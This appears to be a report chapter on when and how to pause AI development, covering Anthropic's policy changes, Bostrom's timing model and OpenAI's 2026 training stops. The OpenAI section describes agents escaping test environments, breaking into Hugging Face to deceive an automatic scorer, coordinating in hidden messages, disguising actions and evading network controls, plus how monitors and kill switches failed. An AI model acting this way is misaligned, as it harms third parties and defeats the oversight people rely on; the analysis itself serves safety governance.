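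METR had recommended an escape clause of this sort from the start. A developer could keep developing its models if it thought rivals posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried every other way to stop them. It would then have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's 2023 exception was narrower. The company could imagine loosening its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments.

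### From a promise to a plan

According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough for "confident predictions about the precise buffer". It kept the fourfold testing interval but replaced the three-month schedule with a six-month one, because quarterly tests had left its staff too little time to improve their methods. It also decided that the self-copying abilities in its original threshold did not require level 3 safeguards and would instead trigger further testing. In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below.

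After these changes, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. But it no longer included a number that outsiders could compare with the testing interval.

Anthropic removed the general promise in February 2026. The version of July 2026 sets out what the whole industry should do at each threshold, and says that Anthropic cannot commit to following those recommendations alone. It still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which means one that has passed the threshold for automating AI research:

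- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It would delay until it could make a strong argument that the risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead.
- **Its competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It would delay until its own precautions were at least as good.

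Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider a pause in other cases. But the two promises now depend on forecasts about other companies as well as tests of its own models. Clear evidence about what a rival will build soon is hard to get, especially when companies keep their strongest models private. If Anthropic is unsure whether it is ahead, the first promise does not apply.

One way for Anthropic to cross its threshold for automated research is to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate it achieved before AI contributed much, with automation plausibly the main cause and further acceleration likely. METR's October estimate for Anthropic, about twice the historical rate, is close to that threshold, although the two baselines may differ. Under the old policy, a finding that AI had dramatically accelerated research would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down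 unilaterally if its safeguards were not ready. Under the new policy, crossing the threshold leads to an outside review if the company has heavily redacted its public risk report, and to a delay only in the two situations above.

### Anthropic's reasons, and the objections

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite: its tests had not shown clearly whether models had crossed the thresholds, governments had become less interested in regulating AI, and no company could build the strongest safeguards alone. For the last reason, it cited a RAND report that found security against the most capable state hackers is not currently possible. Anthropic also argued that if careful companies stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. It conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for, so it withdrew the promise based on a forecast about its competitors.

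Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025 and led the work on the new version. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build the matching safeguards in that time without a pause that might last years. He thought it would be a mistake for one company to pause alone, because some rivals would see the pause as an opportunity. The earlier version had also put pressure on the staff who judged the tests. A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have badly damaged the company, and Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find that it hadn't, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

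When a company polices its own promise to pause, it is penalized for honestly reporting danger. This conflict of interest is a serious flaw, and it gets worse as the stakes rise. Removing the penalty makes honest reports easier, but then a report of danger no longer stops development. An outside body that ran the tests and ordered the pause could have kept the penalty without the same conflict of interest, although Anthropic could not create one with power over its rivals. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the research institute GovAI, considers an intermediate arrangement in which developers agree to pause together when one of them finds a dangerous model.

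In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Another argued that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and that a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals, but he accepts that the company is responsible for the impression it gave. His 2023 essays support his account of his own goals, since they mostly describe such policies as a route to regulation. Anthropic itself is harder to defend, because its September 2023 policy commits it to pause whenever its ability to scale outstrips its safeguards, and the emergency exception does not cover ordinary competition.

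Karnofsky does not believe such a policy will lead any frontier company to slow down significantly by choice. OpenAI did stop some of its training in 2026, as a later section describes, but for no more than two weeks at a time.

### Can the tests support a decision to stop?

The best evidence comes from biology, where Anthropic has two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team developing a novel weapon could use it instead of recruiting a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred.

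Anthropic switched on its level 3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was small. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. At ninefold annual growth, effective compute rises about fivefold in nine months, which uses up most of the 2023 buffer. Anthropic reports that, in its experience, more powerful models are available by the time a laboratory study ends.

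By mid-2026 the uncertainty had moved to the higher threshold. In June Anthropic (2026) released a model in two forms, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the higher threshold, but was much less sure than it had been about earlier models. It treated Claude Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 in September as having reached the lower threshold, and in November judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Anthropic had redefined the higher threshold in May to fit the threat it had in mind more closely, so judgements from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

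Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the November judgement but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. The record so far cannot settle that doubt, because testers would correctly find a series of models not yet dangerous before either a gradual rise in capability or a sudden jump.

Developers could rely less on tests during training if they could predict a model's abilities beforehand. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes some success at this. OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final training loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems from models that had used at most a thousandth. But OpenAI warned that some abilities remained hard to predict, and solving short programming problems is very different from designing a weapon. The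 wider review in an earlier section gives less reason for confidence, since only 18 of its 46 tasks improved smoothly with scale.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to forecast each model's abilities before training, including the chance that it would reach the next safety level. The forecasts were for internal use, and Anthropic described them only as a way to inform executives and the board. If published, they would be the ideal evidence here, because anyone could compare them with the later test results.

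Anthropic's best reply is that it doesn't need certainty to act. When it could not rule out the lower biological risk, it added the safeguards anyway, and Karnofsky credits the policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with weapons. Acting on doubt worked because those safeguards were a manageable burden. A company has much more reason to wait for proof when the required response is to stop training for years, and by Anthropic's own account that proof comes late. Anthropic now publishes reports on its models' risks every three to six months and plans to have outsiders review them.

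*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes a different remedy, which is to agree on intermediate levels in advance. If the only threshold is the dangerous capability itself, any missing piece of evidence counts towards a finding that the model has not reached it. With intermediate levels, partial evidence would trigger extra precautions, and the company would have to justify not taking them. This would reduce the pressure Karnofsky describes, because no single finding would have such serious consequences for the company. It would help less with a sudden jump in capability, since a model could pass several levels between tests.

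## Bostrom's timing model: when a pause gains most

Under the company commitments, test results determine when to stop. In a 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom tries to calculate when a pause would do the most good and how long it should last. Much of his earlier work argued for protecting humanity's long-term future, but here he takes a person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist, and looks for the launch date for superintelligence that would give them the longest and best lives.

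Bostrom argues that waiting does harm, because about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. He therefore compares building one to risky heart surgery rather than Russian roulette, since the patient will die without the operation.

Bostrom's simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a successful launch held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. An immediate launch then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

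### The decision rule

The choice is less stark if people can wait while safety research lowers the risk. The basic model needs four quantities:

- **p₀, the initial risk:** the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- **g, the rate of safety progress:** the share of the remaining risk that a year of safety work removes. The formula uses the continuous version, r = −ln(1 − g).
- **m₀, the death rate before launch:** 1/40, or 2.5% a year.
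- **m₁, the death rate after a successful launch:** 1/1,400, or about 0.07% a year.

The best time to wait is then

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero, if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Put another way, people should wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), and then launch.

The rule compares how much one more year of waiting lowers the risk with how many people die during that year. Suppose safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. When the risk is 50%, another year lowers it by about five percentage points. Meanwhile 2.5% of people die, half of whom the launch would probably have killed anyway, so waiting is worthwhile. When the risk is 10%, another year lowers it by only one point, which is less than the share of people who die waiting. The gain and the loss are equal when the risk is 19%.

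| Risk removed each year | Risk at which to launch | Wait from 20% initial risk | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The waiting times come from Bostrom's table, except for 31.4 years, which comes from his formula. His table misprints it as 14.3, an error that a commenter found by rerunning the model. The second column also follows from the formula.

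Slow and fast safety progress can both favour a short wait. If research removes 1% of the risk a year, waiting achieves little while people keep dying. If it removes 90% a year, most of the risk is soon gone. The best wait is longest when progress falls between these rates, or when the initial risk is so high that even slow progress is worth waiting for.

Bostrom then adds people's preferences to the model. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, distant centuries of life count for less and there is less reason to hurry. With a 50% initial risk and 1% progress, this discounting changes the recommendation from an immediate launch to a 29-year wait. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the recommendation changes back to an immediate launch. Aversion to gambling with one's life, modeled with a standard formula from health economics, moderately lengthens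 most waits.

### Why a late pause gains more

Under the assumptions so far, it makes no difference when the delay comes. If safety work removed 10% of the risk every year, a year's pause now would lower the risk at launch by the same amount as a year's pause later. The case for pausing late depends on the further assumption that researchers learn much faster once they can study the dangerous system itself.

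Bostrom calls the rapid safety progress that becomes possible once the system exists the "safety windfall". Before then, researchers have to work with weaker models and guess which methods will carry over. Afterwards, they can run the real system in a closed environment, look for its failures and perhaps use it to speed up their own work. Progress then slows because the easiest discoveries come first. A later section covers Amodei's related argument about today's models.

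In Bostrom's scenarios, safety work reduces risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after the system exists, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for the following five years, and 2% after that. The first 3.6 months cut the risk by 30%, which would take 3.4 years at the ordinary 10% rate.

The table compares steady progress with two of these scenarios. All three rows include the 3% discount, the doubled quality of life and the aversion to gambling.

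| Safety progress | Pause from 5% initial risk | From 20% | From 50% | From 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 10% a year, system exists now | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |
| Windfall, system exists now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 4.1 years | 6.3 years |
| Windfall, system arrives after five years of 10% progress | 1.5 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 3.0 years |

If the initial risk is 50%, the windfall halves the wait, but the launch goes ahead at a risk of about 20% with or without it. If the initial risk is 5%, there is a reason to pause only with the windfall.

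If people could also choose how fast to develop the system, hurrying would be better in many scenarios. Bostrom summarises this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning fast development followed by a pause before launch. In the last row, with an initial risk of 20%, the default launch comes after 5.3 years, at a risk of about 8%. Under the model, it is better to skip the five years of development, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 10%, because the launch then comes four years sooner.

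The exact pause lengths deserve little weight. Bostrom's table of eight scenarios and seven initial risks includes 44 cases with a recommended pause. In 32 of them, the pause lasts 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which he assumes safety progress slows. If the first burst of safety progress lasted six months instead of 3.6, many of the 3.6-month pauses would be longer. He offers no data for the 70% and 25% rates. The idea behind them is plausible and resembles Belrose's complaint that safety researchers learn little without strong models, but nobody has yet measured how much such a pause would achieve.

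### Three abilities the model takes for granted

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes three things people need to develop advanced AI safely: progress in safety, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to restrain development. Bostrom's calculation depends on forecasts of all three.

Developers must first recognise when to stop. In the model, the system becomes available on one clear date and people launch it on another. Bostrom acknowledges that the real process may be gradual, and expects the same trade-offs to apply. But a gradual process makes a short pause easy to mistime. Anthropic's doubts about its lower biological threshold lasted more than nine months, over twice as long as the first period of rapid safety progress in the model.

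They must also estimate how fast safety is improving. With an initial risk of 50%, a planner who thinks safety work removes half the remaining risk each year would wait 3.9 years and expect to launch at a risk of 3.4%. If safety work actually removes only 10% a year, the risk at that launch is 33%. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, also puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, but that forecast is for the world's current path, not for a launch today.

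Tests during the pause could correct such mistakes. Bostrom models a simple version in which the decision-maker starts without knowing which of seven risk levels is true. The system is tested each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. With tests, the best plan is to launch after good results and wait after bad ones, instead of pausing for a fixed time. In the scenario where the system arrives after five years of 10% progress, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to 3.0 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario, testing shortens the pause by two years and slightly raises the risk.

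This is a better design than a fixed six-month pause because the evidence determines when the pause ends. But the tests are weak, since a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. The model also leaves out systems that behave well only while people are testing them, so no test result is faked.

Finally, somebody must be able to start the pause and end it. Bostrom worries most about ending it. He compares the decision-maker to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water, because one more delay seems sensible on each planned launch date. People who are neither old nor ill may also always prefer to wait, and by the time they are old, others who prefer to wait have taken their place. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) gives an economic reason for the same fear. AI progress depends on a huge flow of investment, and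 if a pause interrupted it, investors might not return. That seems more likely after a pause of several years than after one of 3.6 months.

### Missing the moment

One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calls its plan to advance quickly and pause late "the Tokyo Drift strategy", after the stunt of accelerating towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second. The objection is serious because a late pause achieves nothing if capability jumps past the point where developers meant to stop.

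The model's numbers give a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose the initial risk is 50% and five years of ordinary safety work lower it to 30%. Pausing for 1.3 years before the system exists lowers the risk further, to 26%. Planning to pause for 1.3 years afterwards lowers it to 15% if developers succeed, but leaves it at 30% if they miss the moment. The late pause gives the lower average risk if its chance of success is above about 27%.

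That threshold is low, but it assumes that the only consequence of missing the moment is losing the pause. Developers who failed to notice what they had built would probably have weaker controls on it. If those weaker controls doubled the risk to about 60%, the late pause would need to succeed about three-quarters of the time. The argument for pausing late therefore holds up well if progress is smooth, but it is much weaker if Yudkowsky is right that the dangerous change could come abruptly and that the system might hide it.

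Short forecasts also leave less time between an early pause and a late one. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, suggests a median date of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows development down. Jurkovic thinks that in many scenarios where the leading company fails to solve alignment in time, avoiding catastrophe requires a pause or aggressive pacing within six to 12 months. On that forecast, even someone who favors a late pause should already be preparing for it.

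### Losing the race

Bostrom recognizes that nobody controls the date. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions. This needs no new regulator, and it ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that the current leader, whoever it is, has a lead of a few months.

That is enough time to gain some of the benefit. In the example above, the first 3.6 months lower the risk from 30% to 21%, nearly two-thirds of the reduction that the full 1.3 years would achieve. But the leader's safety work lowers the risk only if the leader's system determines the outcome, so it may protect nobody if a less careful rival launches first.

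A longer pause would require rivals to agree. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, both countries could suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that a short delay would be enough and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate. If a government waits for the ideal technical moment to pause, it may have no time left to negotiate.

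Lifland and Bostrom also differ over how much risk to accept. If progress cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, Bostrom's basic rule is to launch once the risk falls to 19%. At that rate, reducing a 50% risk to 1% would take 37 years.

### Future generations

Critics of the paper most often object that it leaves out everyone not yet born. If all 8 billion people die in an AI catastrophe, the model counts their lost years but not those of all later generations. One commenter called this stance "deeply sociopathic" as a basis for public decisions, and argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked humanity's survival for a slim chance of immortality.

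Another commenter estimated the omission's effect by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20% and 10% progress, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years. By the model's formula, the risk at launch falls from 19% to about 6%. People would still expect to live about 1,000 years.

The trade-off changes again if the aim is humanity's survival. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that delay gives researchers more time for alignment but leaves humanity exposed for longer to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, that a superintelligence might prevent. Delay lowers the total risk if the danger from AI is high compared with the others. In Bostrom's formula, this means replacing the individual death rate with the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity, and setting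 the later rate to zero. With an illustrative chance of 0.1% a year, the eight-month wait becomes 29 years, and with 1% it becomes eight years.

Binder (2021) had reached a similar conclusion in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. In that model, humanity could rationally accept risks of a few percent, but people who care only about their own survival should accept larger ones.

Bostrom replies that he regards the person-affecting view as only one voice in a "moral parliament", but thinks its implications are worth working out separately. He also argues that governments behave more as if they cared about their current citizens than about all possible future people. That fairly describes most budgets, but few voters would be indifferent to human extinction even if it didn't shorten their own lives. Bostrom had planned a second analysis of how to minimise the risk to humanity's future,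 but says he may never write it.

### Other objections

Some critics accept the focus on living people but dispute the assumptions about their lives. One complained that 1,400 years was arbitrary, and that a million would favour an immediate launch in all but extreme cases. The formula doesn't support this. With a 50% initial risk and 10% progress, even endless life shortens the wait only from 9.4 years to 9.1, because people also want to survive the launch. Assuming a smaller benefit changes the wait far more. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the wait at a 20% initial risk would grow from eight months to almost 11 years.

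Another asked why the paper gives no probability that ordinary medicine will extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom shows that a large fall in death rates would lengthen the best pause, and he agrees that progress against ageing would be a good reason to wait. But he treats such a fall as a variation on the model and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

The model also averages over people. In a footnote, Bostrom says its risk can be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. A commenter pointed out that, on this reading, killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would count as an improvement in the simplest version. Adding risk aversion makes the model more cautious, but it still doesn't account for whether the people who would die have agreed.

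Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and he lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire, from secret military projects to an overhang. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, predicted that people would quote the paper as a general case for speeding up AI development, whatever its caveats, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, titled its summary of the paper "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

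## OpenAI's training stops in 2026

Bostrom's late pause depends on developers recognising when to stop. In 2026 OpenAI stopped parts of its frontier work three times, never because of a forecast. Each stop followed the discovery that AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves) had got past controls meant to keep them off the internet.

### The three stops

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Sam Altman called the break-in "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026).

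In the first stop, OpenAI immediately paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It soon restored a limited, more secure way to execute code, then decided case by case what else could resume. The stop had no single end date, and on 18 August much of the work on Astra, a forthcoming model, was still on hold pending stricter isolation.

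The second stop was a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI announced it on 18 August, but Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, dates it to late July, so it overlapped with the first. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them to look for weaknesses (red-teaming) and extend its monitoring. It said it slowed down because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. OpenAI reached that judgement about Astra on 7 August, so if Kahn's dating is right, the incident probably started the pause and Astra's abilities mainly raised the standard for resuming.

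The delay was also longer than "two weeks". OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August, while the company used smaller runs to test the safeguards and gather more evidence that the models behaved as intended.

The third stop began on 20 September. An agent training on a search task with a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's two conditions for resuming, which were to confirm that it had closed the gap and to do more red-teaming. The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

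### Repairs set the length

A pause that follows an accident lasts as long as the repairs, because the danger has already arrived (T is zero in the first section's formula). Engineers can meet this lifting condition in days or weeks, unlike the one in FLI's superintelligence statement, which is scientific consensus.

The weakness is that engineers repair the failure they know about. OpenAI's August measures included stronger network isolation, yet an agent found another network gap 33 days after the announcement. OpenAI had warned in August that "future incidents may not resemble this one", but the next one did, which suggests an incomplete repair more than a new kind of failure.

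OpenAI also resumed some work before it had published a full explanation. In July it said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's answers. By late August investigators knew that most of these agents could already work out the answers and had broken in to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. OpenAI published its full account on 26 August, eight days after it had described the two-week pause in the past tense. The pause would have been longer if it had lasted until outsiders could examine the cause.

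### Whether anyone had foreseen the incidents

Researchers have known for at least a decade about the general problem of reward hacking, in which AI systems find unintended ways to score well. METR had already documented dozens of cases at the major AI companies of agents acting against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

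OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 required internal safeguards during development once a model reached the Critical level. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, named Astra as the first model the company had placed at that level. The requirement therefore did not cover the main attacker in the Hugging Face break-in, an internal research model about as large as the already released GPT-5.6 Sol. This gap is a serious problem for the capability thresholds described earlier, because a model's behaviour and the weakness of its surroundings also affect when it becomes dangerous.

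The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that the company also had evidence of this particular failure. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who responded to a related outage in early July didn't know how significant what the team had seen was. Their repairs happened to erase the agents' messages, and the hacking tests resumed. By 8 July the agents were communicating again. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, three days before an internal alert led OpenAI to investigate.

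When OpenAI reviewed its records, it found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised communication had both increased during a training run that contributed to the research model. Someone could have extrapolated these trends, but nobody had been following them. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it didn't run its monitors on these tests. The claim may overstate how early the monitors would have raised an alert, because OpenAI refined its monitoring methods on this incident.

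The scale was harder to foresee. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days that two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent at OpenAI. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, had expected a few agents to have escaped separately. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra writes that 1,200 agents, all meant to work alone, had formed large teams, and 700 worked together on the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Some gave up the chance to finish their own task in order to help the others.

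People at OpenAI had already seen both the escape and the messaging, so at least those parts of the July incident were not inherently unpredictable. The size of the event looks more like one of Sornette's dragon kings, because communication turned many separate cheats into one large attack, and the messages were an early sign of this. This is an interpretation of a single event, and much of the evidence comes from OpenAI. Redwood Research notes that checking the claims in OpenAI's report was outside the scope of the investigation.

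Before the September escape, OpenAI's argument that the training was safe rested on two assumptions, according to the company's report as quoted by Prokerala: the model had no route to the live internet, and monitors would notice if it found one. The first assumption was wrong. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) reports that monitoring caught the agent, but the alert did not lead to the expected stop. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch had failed.

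### Preparing to stop quickly

When nobody can predict when a danger will arise, one policy is to continue development but prepare to stop quickly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, is the most developed example so far. It requires a model to pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and another before public release.

OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access during research, a safeguard that doesn't require predicting what an agent would do with a connection. OpenAI does not claim that the barriers to access are unbreakable, and it uses teams of its own models to look for ways through them. Those tests are useful only if the models search as well as they can. Once a model passes the first review, employees can use it with access to the internet and company systems, so safety then depends much more on the model's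 behaviour and on monitoring.

If an agent does get out, OpenAI can halt it with a central system described in OpenAI's *Control Room*. The system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system itself fails.

The 35 seconds are only the last part of the response. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and staff then had another 30 minutes to show it was a false alarm before they had to pause the work. If the response took the full hour, the last 35 seconds would be about 1% of it. In July, nearly eight weeks passed between the first observation and the alert that exposed the attack, so a faster switch would have made almost no difference. A more important change is that OpenAI's system now pauses work automatically when a research model reaches the internet. This removes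 the delay while people decide, but only for events someone has defined in advance.

This readiness has a continuing cost. In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation used by the work it monitors.

The most demanding measure is the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". FLI made a similar argument in 2023, but OpenAI uses it as a reason for better documentation.

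A developer can use a safety case to decide when to stop, without any forecast. The safety case lists the assumptions that must hold for the work to be safe, so the developer can stop as soon as one proves false, as OpenAI did in September. This doesn't work for assumptions that nobody wrote down.

### Whether small accidents come first

Preparing to stop fast works if the first harmful surprise is small enough to survive and learn from, and OpenAI's practice relies on that being true. On 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) about a different model. Employees testing that model had seen failures that OpenAI's evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and then restored limited access. It concluded that the experience "reinforced the value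 of iterative deployment", the practice of releasing models in stages and learning from each one.

The events of 2026 support this approach. The July attack did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products, and it led the company to extend its monitoring, delay training and start rewriting its safety framework. The September escape was much smaller, and the monitors caught it. There is also reason to expect accidents in this order, because the agents learned to break into systems before they became good at hiding it. They caused an outage, got in each other's way and left a long written record, and some refused to take part.

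It is somewhat reassuring that so many incidents have occurred without a catastrophe. OpenAI disclosed six more in September (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026), and in November California sued the company over at least 80 escapes from test environments. If 80 incidents were independent and equally likely to become catastrophic, the absence of a catastrophe would imply, with 95% confidence, that the chance per incident was at most 3.7%. But many of them probably had the same causes. If only 20 were independent, the limit would be 14%. Neither figure applies to a more capable model, because the same kind of escape might then do much more harm.

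Many of the small accidents also failed to serve as warnings, because OpenAI found them only when it reviewed its records after the larger July attack. A company with few known incidents may have better safeguards, or it may have looked less carefully for incidents. Anthropic said in August that its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But METR says that Anthropic has reported agents escaping their test environments to cheat.

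A more capable system might give no useful warning at all. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, an agent had disguised one action as another. It did this to fool the automatic scorer, but the same trick could mislead a person reading the record. Cotra thinks the agents could easily have hidden more from people if they had been trying to, and is not sure there will be another warning this clear before it is too late. She also expects that within six months frontier agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company. (Amodei's projection of six to 12 months from the same incident belongs to the next section.)

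One commenter on Cotra's essay preferred a simpler explanation, that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task. OpenAI's experiments partly support this. The research model's tendency to attack infrastructure on the same test could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The July behaviour depended heavily on the test conditions and should not be treated as typical of released models. The simpler explanation is less reassuring about concealment, because an agent that is only trying to get a high score can still have a reason to falsify its records.

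OpenAI's repairs could also make future warnings rarer without removing the danger. The company is training new models not to repeat what the agents did in July, and its monitors rely partly on models' written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points to research showing that this reasoning does not always reveal a model's real goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions. If that design fails, OpenAI's staff would see fewer incidents, just as they would if the repairs had worked, but the tendency behind the incidents would remain.

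## A waiting period on AI that builds AI: the 2026 pacing proposals

OpenAI's three stops in 2026 each followed an accident and lasted until engineers had made repairs. Over the same months, people across the industry began asking for "pacing", a way to slow frontier development before the next accident. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) prefers pacing to a pause because development might resume in a worse position after a pause. But Leicht also complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice. By the end of November there was one definite proposal, a waiting period before a new model may help build its successors.

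### The staff letter of July

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of companies that build frontier models published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and some smaller firms, and included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reports that a day later the letter had 1,224 signatures and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. FLI's 2023 letter had about as many signatures when Fortune first covered it, but everyone who signed "Pacing the Frontier" worked for a company that might have to slow down.

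The signatories wanted the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the aim as being able to slow AI development if it ever becomes necessary, and the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

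According to the letter, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and it is hard to predict how much this will accelerate progress. Someone who holds that view can sensibly ask for the means to slow down before deciding when to use them. This applies the policy of preparing to stop fast to a whole industry. But the letter doesn't specify what would trigger a slowdown, how long it would last or what would end it, so governments would have to decide all three later.

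The companies wanted help from governments because none of them gains much by slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting, although both would be better off if they cooperated. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, Sam Altman said OpenAI might have to pace development to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities.

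### Amodei's case for slowing down

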